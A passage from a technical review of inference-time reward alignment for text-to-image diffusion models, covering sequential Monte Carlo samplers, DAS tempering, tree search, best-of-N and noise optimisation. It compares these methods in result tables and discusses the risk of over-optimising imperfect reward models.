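A regularised version comes much closer to the tilted distribution. It separates the strength of steering, λ, from the weight α on staying close to the pretrained model. It adds a pull of λα·∇log p_t(x_t) towards images that are likely under the pretrained model, and multiplies the sampler's noise by √(1 + 2λα) to keep the samples spread out. This pull and the reward gradient are both scaled by σ_t². Takakura and colleagues prove that the distribution of the samples approaches the tilted distribution as λ grows, under smoothness conditions that are hard to check for real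 images.

The image experiments compared the plain version with DOIT, a 2026 method that estimates the exact term from samples, and SVDD, a 2024 method that selects among candidates. Each score is the reward being optimised, averaged over 32 images of a lion.

| Generator and reward | No steering | DOIT | SVDD | Steepest Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward | −0.39 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
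| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 20.97 | 21.38 | 21.84 | 21.90 |
| FLUX.1-dev, ImageReward | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 1.66 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 21.45 | 22.10 | 22.42 | 22.62 |

Results for two other prompts were similar, although SVDD was marginally ahead on PickScore with Stable Diffusion. These results show that Steepest Guidance is a strong optimiser, but they measure only the reward being optimised. The more relevant test used blueness as the reward and ImageReward as a held-out check. At comparable blueness, the regularised version scored higher on ImageReward than the plain one, so the added pull towards the pretrained model reduced the damage from optimising this deliberately crude reward.

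## Steering sampling with a population of candidates

Gradient guidance follows one image at a time. If the approximate gradient pushes that image too hard, or leaves it in a poor mode, nothing later corrects the mistake. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead denoises several candidates, called particles, in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. With infinitely many particles, SMC samples from the tilted distribution exactly, even when its guidance is approximate. Each particle takes about as much compute as generating a whole image, so people often use only 4 to 16, and much of the recent research concerns the problems caused by using so few.

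### Propose, weight, resample

A developer can generate N images with the pretrained model, give each the weight exp(r(x)/α), and pick one at random in proportion to the weights. As N grows, the distribution of the chosen image approaches the tilted distribution. But if the tilted distribution favours images that the pretrained model produces once in a million attempts, N has to be in the millions, and the developer discards nearly all of the images.

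SMC spreads the selection over the denoising steps, so poor candidates don't use up a full run of the sampler. Write r̂(x_t) for the reward of the denoised prediction from x_t. All particles start as pure noise, and each step has three parts:

1. Propose: each particle draws its next, slightly cleaner image from a distribution m(x_{t−1} | x_t), which can be the pretrained model's own denoising step or a modified one.
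2. Weight: each particle gets a weight w, given below.
3. Resample: the sampler draws N particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights, so it copies some and drops others.

The weight is

w = [ p_pre(x_{t−1} | x_t) · exp(r̂(x_{t−1})/α) ] / [ m(x_{t−1} | x_t) · exp(r̂(x_t)/α) ]

The exponentials increase a particle's weight if its predicted reward rose during the step and decrease it if the predicted reward fell. The other factor corrects for sampling from the proposal instead of the pretrained model. If the proposal was ten times as likely as the pretrained model to produce an image, this factor divides that particle's weight by ten.

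In principle, the early predictions can be wrong without spoiling the final result. If the proposal is the pretrained step and the starting noise is given the weight exp(r̂(x_T)/α), multiplying the weights along a particle's path cancels every intermediate prediction and leaves only exp(r(x_0)/α). For example, if a misleading blur raises a particle's predicted score from 5 to 7 and the score then falls back to 5, the particle gains and then loses the same factor. The cancellation only helps if other particles survive the jump, because resampling can't bring back a dropped particle.

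Resampling also reduces variety. Copies of a particle share their history and differ only through the noise added in later steps, which is why flow models need the stochastic sampler here. A common precaution is to resample only when the weights have become very unequal, as measured by the effective sample size falling below a threshold. If the weights W_1, …, W_N sum to one, the effective sample size is 1/(W_1² + … + W_N²). It equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight.

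Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe an ideal proposal. It multiplies the pretrained probability of each possible next image by E[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_{t−1}], the same expectation as in the exact guidance term, and chooses the starting noise in the same way. All particles would then have equal weights, and even a single particle would be a true sample from the tilted distribution. Nobody can compute that expectation for a real generator, so practical methods approximate it in the proposal, the weights, or both.

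### Where the reward enters

The Twisted Diffusion Sampler (TDS, 2023) uses the reward in both its proposal and its weights. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the proposal as the pretrained denoising step with its mean shifted by (σ_t²/α)·∇r̂(x_t), which is ordinary gradient guidance. The weights follow the formula above, so with enough particles they correct the errors in the guidance.

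Feynman-Kac steering (2025) moves the particles with the pretrained model's ordinary steps and uses the reward only to select among them at chosen points during sampling. It needs no gradient, so it works with non-differentiable rewards. Wang and colleagues explain its drawback: the reward affects the particles only after they have moved. If the pretrained model rarely moves them towards high-reward images, most are poor when selection begins, and one or two receive almost all the weight.

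SVDD (2024) generates several possible next steps for each image and keeps one according to its estimated future reward. According to *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, it trains a value function for each model to make those estimates. The SVDD-PM variant avoids this training by scoring the denoised prediction.

| Method | How a particle moves | How selection works |
|---|---|---|
| Feynman-Kac steering | Pretrained step | Particles compete at chosen steps, by predicted reward |
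| SVDD | Several pretrained steps, of which one survives | Only continuations of the same image compete |
| TDS | Pretrained step plus reward gradient | Particles compete, with a correction for the gradient |
| DAS | As in TDS, with the gradient switched on gradually | As in TDS, with the reward switched on gradually |

### DAS and tempering

DAS, short for diffusion alignment as sampling, is the method that Kim and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, in the paper whose title promises alignment "without reward over-optimization". Its main addition to TDS is tempering. At noise level t, the particles aim for the distribution

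π_t(x_t) ∝ p_t(x_t) · exp(λ_t · r̂(x_t)/α)

where λ_t rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image. At the start, this is simply the distribution of the noise. At the end, the denoised prediction is the image itself, so π_0 is the tilted distribution. The reward thus has little influence while the predictions are unreliable.

Kim and colleagues then derive the proposal that makes the weights vary as little as possible from one random draw to another. It is the pretrained Gaussian step multiplied by exp(λ_{t−1}·r̂(x_{t−1})/α). It is hard to sample from, so they replace r̂ with a straight-line approximation around x_t, which gives another Gaussian with the same variance and the mean

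μ(x_t, t) + σ_t² · (λ_{t−1}/α) · ∇r̂(x_t)

where μ is the pretrained model's mean. The weight becomes

w = [ p_pre(x_{t−1} | x_t) · exp(λ_{t−1}·r̂(x_{t−1})/α) ] / [ m(x_{t−1} | x_t) · exp(λ_t·r̂(x_t)/α) ]

If the predicted reward changed linearly, the random part of the step would cancel out of this weight. When the predicted reward rises less than the gradient implied, the particle loses weight relative to the others, a correction that ordinary guidance does not make.

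After k steps, λ is (1 + γ)^k − 1, capped at 1. Kim and colleagues mostly used 100 steps and γ = 0.008. With these settings, λ is 0.08 after 10 steps and 0.49 after 50. It reaches 1 after 87, so the last 13 steps use the full reward.

Suppose four particles have predicted scores of 5, 5.5, 6 and 7, and α = 0.1. To isolate the effect of the reward, suppose also that the scores stay the same during the step and the proposal is the pretrained one.

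| Predicted score | Weight when λ rises by 0.1 | Weight when the full reward applies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | under 0.001% |
| 5.5 | 13% | under 0.001% |
| 6 | 21% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 58% | 99.995% |

With the small increment, the effective sample size is about 2.5, and on average 2.3 of the four resampled particles would be copies of the best one. With the full reward, the effective sample size is 1, and all four would almost certainly be copies of the same particle. If this happened early in sampling, all the remaining computation would go into variations on one blurry image chosen by an unreliable score.

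Tempering applies the selection gradually. If the four scores never changed, the total effect would be the same, because ten increments of 0.1 would multiply up to the same 99.995%. But the scores do change, and by the time the weights have become extreme, the denoised predictions are much closer to finished images. Tempering also weakens the gradient early in sampling, when the usual approximation makes it too strong. Dandapanthula and Boffi's reward damping does the same, but it sets the strength from the remaining uncertainty about the image instead of a fixed schedule.

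### What the theory guarantees

Kim and colleagues prove two results about how DAS behaves as the number of particles N goes to infinity, assuming that the reward, its gradient and the space of images are all bounded.

DAS becomes exact as the number of particles grows. The weighted average over the particles of any bounded, continuous image property, such as brightness, converges to that property's average under the tilted distribution. Most approximate guidance methods have no such guarantee, however much computation they use. But the convergence theorem doesn't give the error for 4 or 16 particles. With a single particle, the weights have no effect, and DAS reduces to gradient guidance with a gradual start.

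The second result concerns how fast the error shrinks. For large N, the error is roughly normal with variance V/N. Kim and colleagues derive an upper bound on V that is never higher with tempering than without it. V itself may not be lower with tempering, though, because each true value could lie anywhere below its bound.

The bound is also far too large to be useful. It contains the factor exp(2R/α), where R is the largest possible reward. R is at least 7 for the aesthetic score, and Kim and colleagues used α = 0.01, so this factor alone has more than 600 digits. The proofs also assume a simple resampling scheme applied at every step, while the experiments used a more refined scheme and resampled only when the effective sample size was low. This change is sensible, but the case for DAS with few particles has to rest on the experiments.

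### Results on Stable Diffusion

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 16 particles and two rewards, the aesthetic score and PickScore. Kim and colleagues compared DAS with fine-tuning by DDPO, AlignProp (with and without a KL penalty), TDPO and, for PickScore, Diffusion-DPO. They also compared it with the gradient guidance methods DPS, FreeDoM and MPGD. They used HPS v2 and ImageReward as held-out rewards and measured diversity with CLIP entropy and LPIPS. None of the test prompts had been used to train the fine-tuned models.

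The fine-tuned models generally reached high rewards but had low held-out scores and little variety, while the guidance methods kept their variety but hardly raised the reward. DAS matched or beat the fine-tuned models on the reward and stayed close to the guidance methods on the other measures. With PickScore as the reward, it beat the fine-tuned models on every measure.

A further comparison gives the PickScore gains for two generators. Its scores are on a scale 100 times smaller than those elsewhere, so 0.22 corresponds to 22.

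| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With DAS | Stable Diffusion XL | With DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (the reward) | 0.220 | 0.256 | 0.225 | 0.255 |
| HPS v2 | 0.284 | 0.303 | 0.285 | 0.306 |
| ImageReward | 0.41 | 1.06 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| CLIP entropy | 46.0 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| LPIPS | 0.662 | 0.647 | 0.568 | 0.608 |

The two generators ended at almost the same PickScore, although Stable Diffusion XL, which used only four particles, remained ahead on ImageReward. A version of Stable Diffusion XL fine-tuned with Diffusion-DPO reached 0.23 on PickScore and 1.24 on ImageReward, so DAS also beat a well-known fine-tuned model here, though it needed much more computation per image.

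DAS can also combine rewards without retraining. Kim and colleagues optimised weighted sums of the aesthetic score and the CLIP score at seven weightings. DAS gave better trade-offs than mixing the parameters of two models that each specialised in one reward, and better than a model fine-tuned on an equal mixture. For a prompt about classic cars, people and a dog, DAS drew the dog whenever the aesthetic score had less than 90% of the weight, while the baselines sometimes left it out.

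Another test treated the aesthetic predictor as a black box with a limit of 1,024 queries. Each method repeatedly generated images, queried their scores, and fitted a substitute reward model to the scores collected so far. SEIKO, the existing method, fine-tunes the generator on each new substitute by backpropagation with a KL penalty. DAS keeps the generator fixed and samples from the tilted distribution for the current substitute, here with four particles. Each method had a UCB version, which adds a bonus for images whose score is uncertain, and a bootstrap version, which uses several substitute models.

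| | SEIKO, UCB | DAS, UCB | SEIKO, bootstrap | DAS, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score (the reward) | 6.88 | 6.77 | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| ImageReward | −0.31 | 1.25 | −1.01 | 1.27 |
| HPS v2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| CLIP entropy | 38.5 | 41.1 | 40.4 | 40.6 |

At nearly the same aesthetic score, ImageReward was about 1.5 points higher with DAS than with the better version of SEIKO. SEIKO's images also had distorted animals. Both methods directly optimised an imperfect substitute for the aesthetic score, which was the true objective in this test. DAS scored slightly lower than the better version of SEIKO on that objective, but did better on qualities that neither the substitute nor the aesthetic score measured.

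The same approach works for rewards without a gradient, because the substitute model has a gradient. With 4,096 queries and a reward for small JPEG files, DAS reduced the average file size from 116 to 71 kilobytes, compared with 84 for DDPO. The CLIP score was 0.26 in all three cases.

### Does DAS avoid over-optimisation?

DAS targets the same tilted distribution as fine-tuning with a KL penalty. When α is small, that distribution can consist almost entirely of artefacts, so sampling it more accurately isn't enough to avoid over-optimisation. Greater accuracy would help only when the target is sound and the other methods don't sample it accurately.

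Kim and colleagues set α so low that their target distribution hardly protects against a reward model's errors. At α = 0.01, a gain of one point in the aesthetic score outweighs the penalty for a KL divergence of up to 100. A divergence of 100 is enough to concentrate sampling on images that the pretrained model would produce about once in 10^43 attempts. For PickScore they used α = 0.0001, at which the gain for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the table would outweigh the penalty for a divergence of up to 360.

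In an ablation with the aesthetic score as the reward, SMC without tempering over-optimised even with 32 particles and scored low on ImageReward. With tempering, 4 or 8 particles were enough for high scores on both measures. The exact schedule mattered little. A faster schedule that reached the full reward after 30 steps also worked, as did an adaptive one that chose each increment from the effective sample size. Tempering also kept the intermediate images closer to those the autoencoder can represent, so the sampler produced fewer unnatural images.

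The samplers with and without tempering have the same target, so the difference between their results must come from how they behave with a limited number of particles. Kim and colleagues think that the target is sound and that tempering brings the samples closer to it, while early errors in the untempered sampler damage the images. Alternatively, the target may itself be over-optimised, and tempering may help because the tempered sampler does not fully reach it.

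Using more particles should help distinguish these, because it brings the samples closer to the target. As Kim and colleagues increased the number from 1 to 128, with PickScore as the reward, the held-out HPS v2 score rose, and DAS stayed ahead of both best-of-N and plain SMC. This supports their view, at least up to 128 particles. But PickScore and HPS v2 both start from CLIP, so they may share errors, and the experiment didn't use the aesthetic score, whose errors are more obvious.

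Using few particles gives some protection against over-optimisation in methods that only select among pretrained steps. If one image in a hundred contains an artefact that the reward model greatly overrates, the chance that at least one of N independent images contains it is 4% for N = 4, 15% for N = 16 and 72% for N = 128. Methods that use a gradient can't count on this protection, because the gradient can lead towards the artefact even if no particle has it yet.

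Other work also treats over-optimisation as a risk of test-time methods. In their survey, Liu and colleagues list potential reward hacking as a drawback of steering by an explicit reward. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* argues that both methods that sample from the tilted distribution and those that maximise it can raise the reward through meaningless noise patterns, because pixels and latent codes have so many unstructured dimensions. The smaller deviation with tempering partly addresses this concern, but it doesn't rule out smooth biases such as gloss.

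The evidence for DAS consists largely of scores from other reward models. To compare its results with human preferences, Kim and colleagues showed sample images for six kinds of prompt. The comparison with fine-tuning is also incomplete, since the penalised version of AlignProp used a single penalty weight, and Passaro and colleagues' later runs show how much that choice matters. The experiments are good evidence that DAS gave better images than these baselines for the same reward. They don't show that it avoids over-optimisation in general, and the title claims more than the theory or the experiments support.

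### Better starting particles

Oh and colleagues argue that SMC with few particles often fails before the first denoising step. The number of particles it needs can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between the proposal and the target. All the methods so far draw their starting noise from the usual Gaussian p_1, whereas the reward favours noise from

π*(x_1) ∝ p_1(x_1) · exp(r̂(x_1)/α)

If only a small fraction ε of starting noises lead to a high predicted reward, and the reward gap is large compared with α, the KL divergence between the target and proposal distributions is at least on the order of log(1/ε). The number of particles needed then grows roughly as a power of 1/ε. This happens with a prompt for a person on top of a car, because few starting noises lead to that layout. Tempering can't fully solve the problem when the number of steps is limited.

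Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Ψ-Sampler*, had already proposed using the reward to choose the starting noise. They point out that the gradient shift in the proposal is proportional to the noise variance, which shrinks to zero near the end of sampling, so guidance can then do little to move a badly placed particle. The good regions are also better connected when the noise is high.

Their sampler takes a random walk through starting noises. From the current noise x, it proposes

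x′ = ρ·x + √(1 − ρ²) · ( ξ + (√h/2)·∇r̂(x)/α )

where ξ is fresh Gaussian noise, h is a step size and ρ = (1 − h/4)/(1 + h/4). It then accepts or rejects the proposal at random, with a probability that makes π* the long-run distribution. Without the gradient, this move would leave a standard Gaussian exactly unchanged, however many dimensions it had. That matters because the starting noise for FLUX contains 65,536 numbers. Standard walks of this type reject nearly every proposal in so many dimensions unless their steps are tiny. The accepted noises, taken at regular intervals along the walk, become the starting particles for SMC.

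Yoon and colleagues report that this gave the best rewards on three tasks: placing objects in given boxes, drawing a given number of objects, and improving aesthetics. But Oh and colleagues found that the walk can get stuck because it moves in small steps. For example, it can stay around a noise that satisfies two of four boxes when every route to a better noise passes through worse ones.

Their remedy is parallel tempering. Four walks run side by side, with α multiplied by 1, 2, 4 and 8. The walks with larger values see a flatter reward and roam more freely. Every few steps, neighbouring walks may exchange their noises, with probability

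min( 1, exp[ (1/T_1 − 1/T_2) · (r̂(x_2) − r̂(x_1))/α ] )

where T_1 < T_2 are their multipliers. If the freer walk has found a noise with a higher reward, the exchange always happens. If its noise is worse by exactly α, the first two walks still exchange 61% of the time. SMC then starts from noises visited by the walk with the original α. (Tempering in DAS changes the reward's strength during sampling, whereas here the different strengths run at the same time.)

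Oh and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX that needs only a few steps, and gave each method 1,000 reward evaluations. Best-of-4 runs four separate walks and keeps the one with the highest reward.

| | TDS | DAS | Ψ-Sampler | Best-of-4 | Parallel tempering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout: the reward | 0.352 | 0.297 | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.376 |
| Layout: ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
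| Counting: error (the reward, lower is better) | 2.08 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 1.61 | 1.34 |
| Counting: ImageReward | −0.24 | −0.33 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Parallel tempering was best on all four measures, and the held-out ImageReward rose along with the rewards. The tests used only 50 layouts and 60 counting prompts, and the advantage came mainly from difficult prompts. On the harder half of the counting prompts, parallel tempering's average error was 1.7, compared with 4.2 for Ψ-Sampler. On the easier half, Ψ-Sampler did better, with 0.6 against 1.0. Ψ-Sampler did no better than TDS on layouts, so a reward-aware start doesn't always help.

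DAS did clearly worse here than its original results suggest. On layouts it had the lowest reward but the second-highest ImageReward, as one would expect if tempering made it optimise more gently. On counting it had a better reward than TDS but a worse ImageReward, which doesn't fit that pattern.

### Learning the proposal

Wang and colleagues try to learn the ideal proposal instead of starting from better noise. Their method keeps the generator's weights fixed and trains a twisting function ψ_t(x_t), which estimates E[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t]. It uses this function to make promising next steps more likely.

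Learning ψ from the particles' own results is unstable at first, because almost all the weight falls on a few lucky particles. Wang and colleagues therefore limit how far each round of learning can move. If P is the current distribution over denoising paths and π is the target, in each round they look for the distribution closest to π within a small KL divergence of P. To get it, they multiply the probability of each path under P by its importance weight raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 would give π itself, and smaller powers flatten the weights so that more paths contribute. They then fit ψ to the reweighted paths and repeat. Reinforcement learning uses similar limits, called trust regions, to stabilise training.

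Wang and colleagues report that their method achieves higher rewards than other test-time methods using the same computation during generation, for both images and text. They also report a trade-off between quality and diversity. Each new reward requires a new round of learning, so the method loses one of the advantages of steering. A perfectly learned ψ would produce the tilted distribution exactly, including any errors of the reward model that α lets through.

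### Looking further ahead

Other methods replace the denoised prediction with something more reliable. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, show that even for a simple two-dimensional mixture, the prediction is little better than random at the highest noise levels. Their method finishes each image and works backwards from its actual reward. It stores the noisy images in a tree, where each branch is a different way of continuing, and repeats four operations:

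1. It walks down the tree, choosing branches with probability proportional to exp(V/α), where V is a branch's estimated value.
2. At a point with room for another branch, it adds one with a pretrained denoising step.
3. It denoises that branch to a finished image and scores it.
4. It updates the values along the path, setting each parent's V to α times the logarithm of the average of exp(V/α) over its branches.

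Each finished image therefore improves later choices, whereas ordinary SMC discards the information from earlier runs. Jain and colleagues prove that the samples approach the tilted distribution as the number of finished images goes to infinity. On text-to-image tasks, a version that searches for the highest reward matched best-of-N with as little as a fifth of the computation.

The update rule gives most influence to the best result. With α = 0.1, a parent with branches worth 5 and 7 gets a value of 6.93, rather than their average of 6. This is correct for the tilted distribution, but one badly overrated image raises the value of every earlier point on its path and leads the search to make more attempts there.

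*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRAILMIX, which extends Feynman-Kac steering with previews that take little compute. At certain points, TRAILMIX finishes a rough copy of each particle in eight large steps, scores the copy, and resamples the originals. It also uses the scores to choose α for each prompt, applying the weakest selection that brings the weighted average reward up to a fixed target. This limits optimisation on prompts that the pretrained model already handles well. For the four particles in the worked example, a target of 5.8 would need no selection, because their plain average is already 5.875, while a target of 6.44 would need α = 1.

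Gourabathina and colleagues compared several methods using ImageReward as the reward, and assessed the results with separate evaluators. GenEval checks objects with a detector and colours with CLIP, and GPT-4o rates how well images match RareBench's unusual combinations of objects. The last two columns show the number of denoising network runs and the number of images scored for each prompt.

| | GenEval, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | GenEval, Stable Diffusion XL | RareBench, several objects, XL | Network runs | Images scored |
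|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 45.3 | 54.0 | 55.4 | 200 | 1 |
| Best of 4 | 53.9 | 63.0 | 62.7 | 800 | 4 |
| Best of 8 | 56.3 | 69.2 | 62.7 | 1,600 | 8 |
| SVDD-PM | 47.5 | 56.2 | 58.3 | 794 | 396 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 53.0 | 61.4 | 60.0 | 800 | 24 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | 52.2 | 63.4 | 60.6 | 916 | 5 |
| TRAILMIX | 56.3 | 69.4 | 69.0 | 928 | 12 |

With four particles, Feynman-Kac steering did slightly worse than generating four images and keeping the best, although it scored six times as many images. The gap may be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. Early resampling replaces independent candidates with near-copies, and with so few particles the lost variety probably outweighs the benefit of selection. SVDD-PM did worse still. Diffusion Tree Sampling needs many finished images to learn from, so four is too few to test it properly.

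The previews account for part of TRAILMIX's advantage. Replacing them with one-step predictions lowered its GenEval score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 56.3 to 54.4. Sixteen-step previews were no better than eight-step ones. Choosing α separately for each prompt matched the best fixed setting on both benchmarks, so its main benefit is less tuning. With only two particles, TRAILMIX did worse than both Feynman-Kac steering and keeping the better of two images.

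GenEval scores rose for all three methods as the number of particles increased to 64, and TRAILMIX with 16 particles did about as well as the other two with 64. So over this range, optimising ImageReward more strongly did not make the images less faithful to their prompts. GenEval doesn't measure how images look, so oversaturation or a repetitive style could have gone unnoticed.

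## Searching for better noise and other inputs

Best-of-N, which did better than several more elaborate methods in Gourabathina and colleagues' comparison, is a search over noise. A deterministic sampler turns each starting noise into one image, so choosing an image means choosing its noise. Other methods search the noise more efficiently or change a different input to the sampler. They can reach much higher rewards than best-of-N, but they can also exploit more of the reward model's errors.

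### Best-of-N

Draw N images for a prompt from the pretrained model, score them, and keep the one with the highest score. Let F(x) be the share of the pretrained model's images that score lower than x. An image x wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability F(x)^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be x, so if no two images tie, the winner's distribution is

p_N(x) = N · F(x)^(N−1) · p_pre(x)

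The KL divergence from the pretrained model is the average of log N + (N − 1)·log F(x) over winning images. The average of log F(x) over winners is −1/N, which gives

KL(p_N ‖ p_pre) = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is about 0.64 for N = 4 and 3.6 for N = 100. Ties make the divergence smaller, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier proofs that the expression is an upper bound.

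The formula for p_N also shows that best-of-N can make an image at most N times as likely as before. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so overrating an artefact further doesn't make it more likely once it ranks first. In the three-image example from the first section, for instance, the pretrained model usually produces images worth 5 or 6, but 1% of the time it produces an artefact worth 3 that the reward model scores at 9.

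| N | Upper bound on KL | Share of artefacts | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 5.33 | 5.27 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 3.9% | 5.88 | 5.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 14.9% | 6.44 | 5.55 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 63.4% | 7.90 | 4.10 |

With N = 16 images, the average reward is about the same as for the tilted distribution at α = 1, but the average true value is 5.55 instead of 4.85. However, the true value peaks at N = 7, and from N = 28 it is lower than the pretrained model's.

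Aminian and colleagues study a softer version, which picks one of the N candidates at random with probability proportional to exp(r/α). Their theory and experiments with language models suggest that this reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

Best-of-N optimises the reward only mildly because it is inefficient. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, 2025) generated 500 images for each of 200 prompts and found that the best score among k images grows roughly with log k. Going from 10 images to 100 therefore raises the best score only about as much as going from 1 to 10.

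### Searching the noise without gradients

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, compared three ways of searching. Random search is best-of-N. The other two stay close to what they have already found:

- **Zero-order search** starts from one noise, tries several others at a fixed small distance from it, generates an image from each, and moves to the noise with the best image. It then repeats the process from there.
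- **Search over paths** denoises a few images partway. It adds fresh noise to each in several different ways, denoises the results a little further than before, and keeps those whose denoised predictions score highest. It repeats this until the images are clean.

Ma and colleagues call over-optimisation by search "verifier hacking". They first saw it in a generator that draws a requested category of object. Selecting the images that a classifier recognised most confidently made the results more recognisable, but the selected images became less varied as the search grew. The two local searches lost less variety, which they attribute to the searches' smaller moves.

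They then applied random search to FLUX.1-dev with 96 images per prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, graded the results out of 100.

| Reward searched on | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

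Searching on either the aesthetic score or the CLIP score lowered the other by about 2–3%, but Gemini's grade rose in every case. Ma and colleagues point out that the search doesn't alter the generator, so each chosen image is still one that the generator could have produced. However, the test used only one image per prompt, so it could not show whether images for the same prompt became less varied. The local searches reached slightly lower rewards here and got slightly lower grades from Gemini, so there is no sign that they protected the images better from over-optimisation.

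The choice of reward model matters more when the prompt specifies details. Riise and colleagues used several reward models to pick the best of 195 images on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that tests whether images match their prompts. Their generator, Infinity, produces images from tokens, but best-of-N works the same way with any generator.

| Reward used to choose | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position | Number |
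|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Aesthetic | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average rank on all three | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

Choosing the prettiest of 195 images gave slightly worse textures and positions than not choosing. Ma and colleagues had also found that choosing this way lowered the texture score with FLUX, from 0.63 to 0.58. ImageReward appears to do best on colour, shape and texture, but the benchmark checks these with a BLIP model, and ImageReward also starts from BLIP, so the two may share errors. The benchmark checks position with an object detector, and on this measure only LLaVA-OneVision, a much larger vision-language model, helped a lot. This fits Su and colleagues'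 finding that older reward models can barely detect where objects are. However, ImageReward did raise the position score with FLUX, from 0.24 to 0.32.

### Following the gradient into the noise

If the reward is differentiable, a search can follow its gradient instead of sampling noise at random. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) do this for all the noise in a stochastic sampler, both the starting noise and the fresh noise at each of 50 steps. Their method, DNO, generates an image, passes the reward gradient back through the whole sampler, adjusts the noise, and repeats. ReNO, also from 2024, similarly adjusts the noise of one-step generators, so the gradient passes through the generator only once per update.

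Tang and colleagues prove that each sufficiently small gradient step raises the average reward, but this is only the reward model's score. They also found a problem that best-of-N does not have. When they asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a black duck and rewarded brightness, measured as the average pixel value, the duck was white after 50 gradient steps.

Their explanation is that the optimised noise no longer resembles Gaussian noise. Gaussian draws in many dimensions share certain regularities, such as having nearly the same length (the square root of the sum of squares). At its standard resolution, Stable Diffusion XL starts from 65,536 random numbers, and the length of this vector is nearly always between 254 and 258. A vector of zeros has the highest probability density, yet a random draw will practically never come close to it. Gradient ascent doesn't preserve these regularities. Because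 a diffusion network is trained only with Gaussian noise, it can make large errors on anything else. The resulting image may also be unlike those the reward model was trained on.

The right length isn't enough, because a vector of 65,536 ones has a length of exactly 256 and is just as implausible. Tang and colleagues therefore test the mean and covariance of the noise. They cut it into m short pieces z_1, …, z_m of k numbers each (usually k = 2) and compute

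M_1 = ‖(1/m) Σ_i z_i‖ and M_2 = ‖(1/m) Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ − I‖

Both should be close to zero. Known inequalities limit the probability that Gaussian noise gives values this large or larger. For the mean, the limit is

p_1 = 2 · exp(−m·M_1²/(2k))

or 1 if that is smaller. There is a similar limit p_2 for the covariance. DNO's regularised version maximises

r(x_0) + γ · E[log p_1 + log p_2]

where γ is a weight and the average is over random shuffles of the noise. Shuffled Gaussian noise is still Gaussian noise, so an abnormal result after any shuffle is a warning sign.

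When Tang and colleagues rewarded brightness for black animals and darkness for white ones, the regulariser slowed the optimisation slightly, but the images matched their prompts much better throughout. With rewards trained on human judgements, the noise drifted more slowly and the regulariser made less difference, though it still stopped HPS v2 and PickScore from falling when they optimised the aesthetic score.

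However, ordinary-looking noise can still produce a rare image. If one starting noise in a million leads to a certain artefact, that noise can still have an ordinary mean and covariance. The regulariser keeps the noise similar to what the diffusion network was trained on, but the resulting images may still be unlike those the reward model was trained on. It would probably also do little to prevent the racial shifts that Abdel Magid and colleagues produced by optimising starting noise, because ordinary noise can produce a picture of a White doctor.

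### Regularising the images instead

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, make a related objection. They show that closeness between two noises does not guarantee closeness between the images, since a tiny change to the starting noise can lead to a very different picture. (They describe DNO as limiting the size of the change to the noise. Its regulariser actually limits how unusual the noise looks, but the objection still applies.) MIRA therefore aims to penalise changes in the images themselves. For an original noise z_0 and an optimised noise z, it minimises

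−r(x_0) + α · KL( p(x_0 | z) ‖ p(x_0 | z_0) )

Nobody can compute this KL divergence for a real generator, so MIRA replaces it with S(z_0) − S(z), where

S(z) = E[ Σ_t σ_t² · ‖∇ log p_t(x_t)‖² ]

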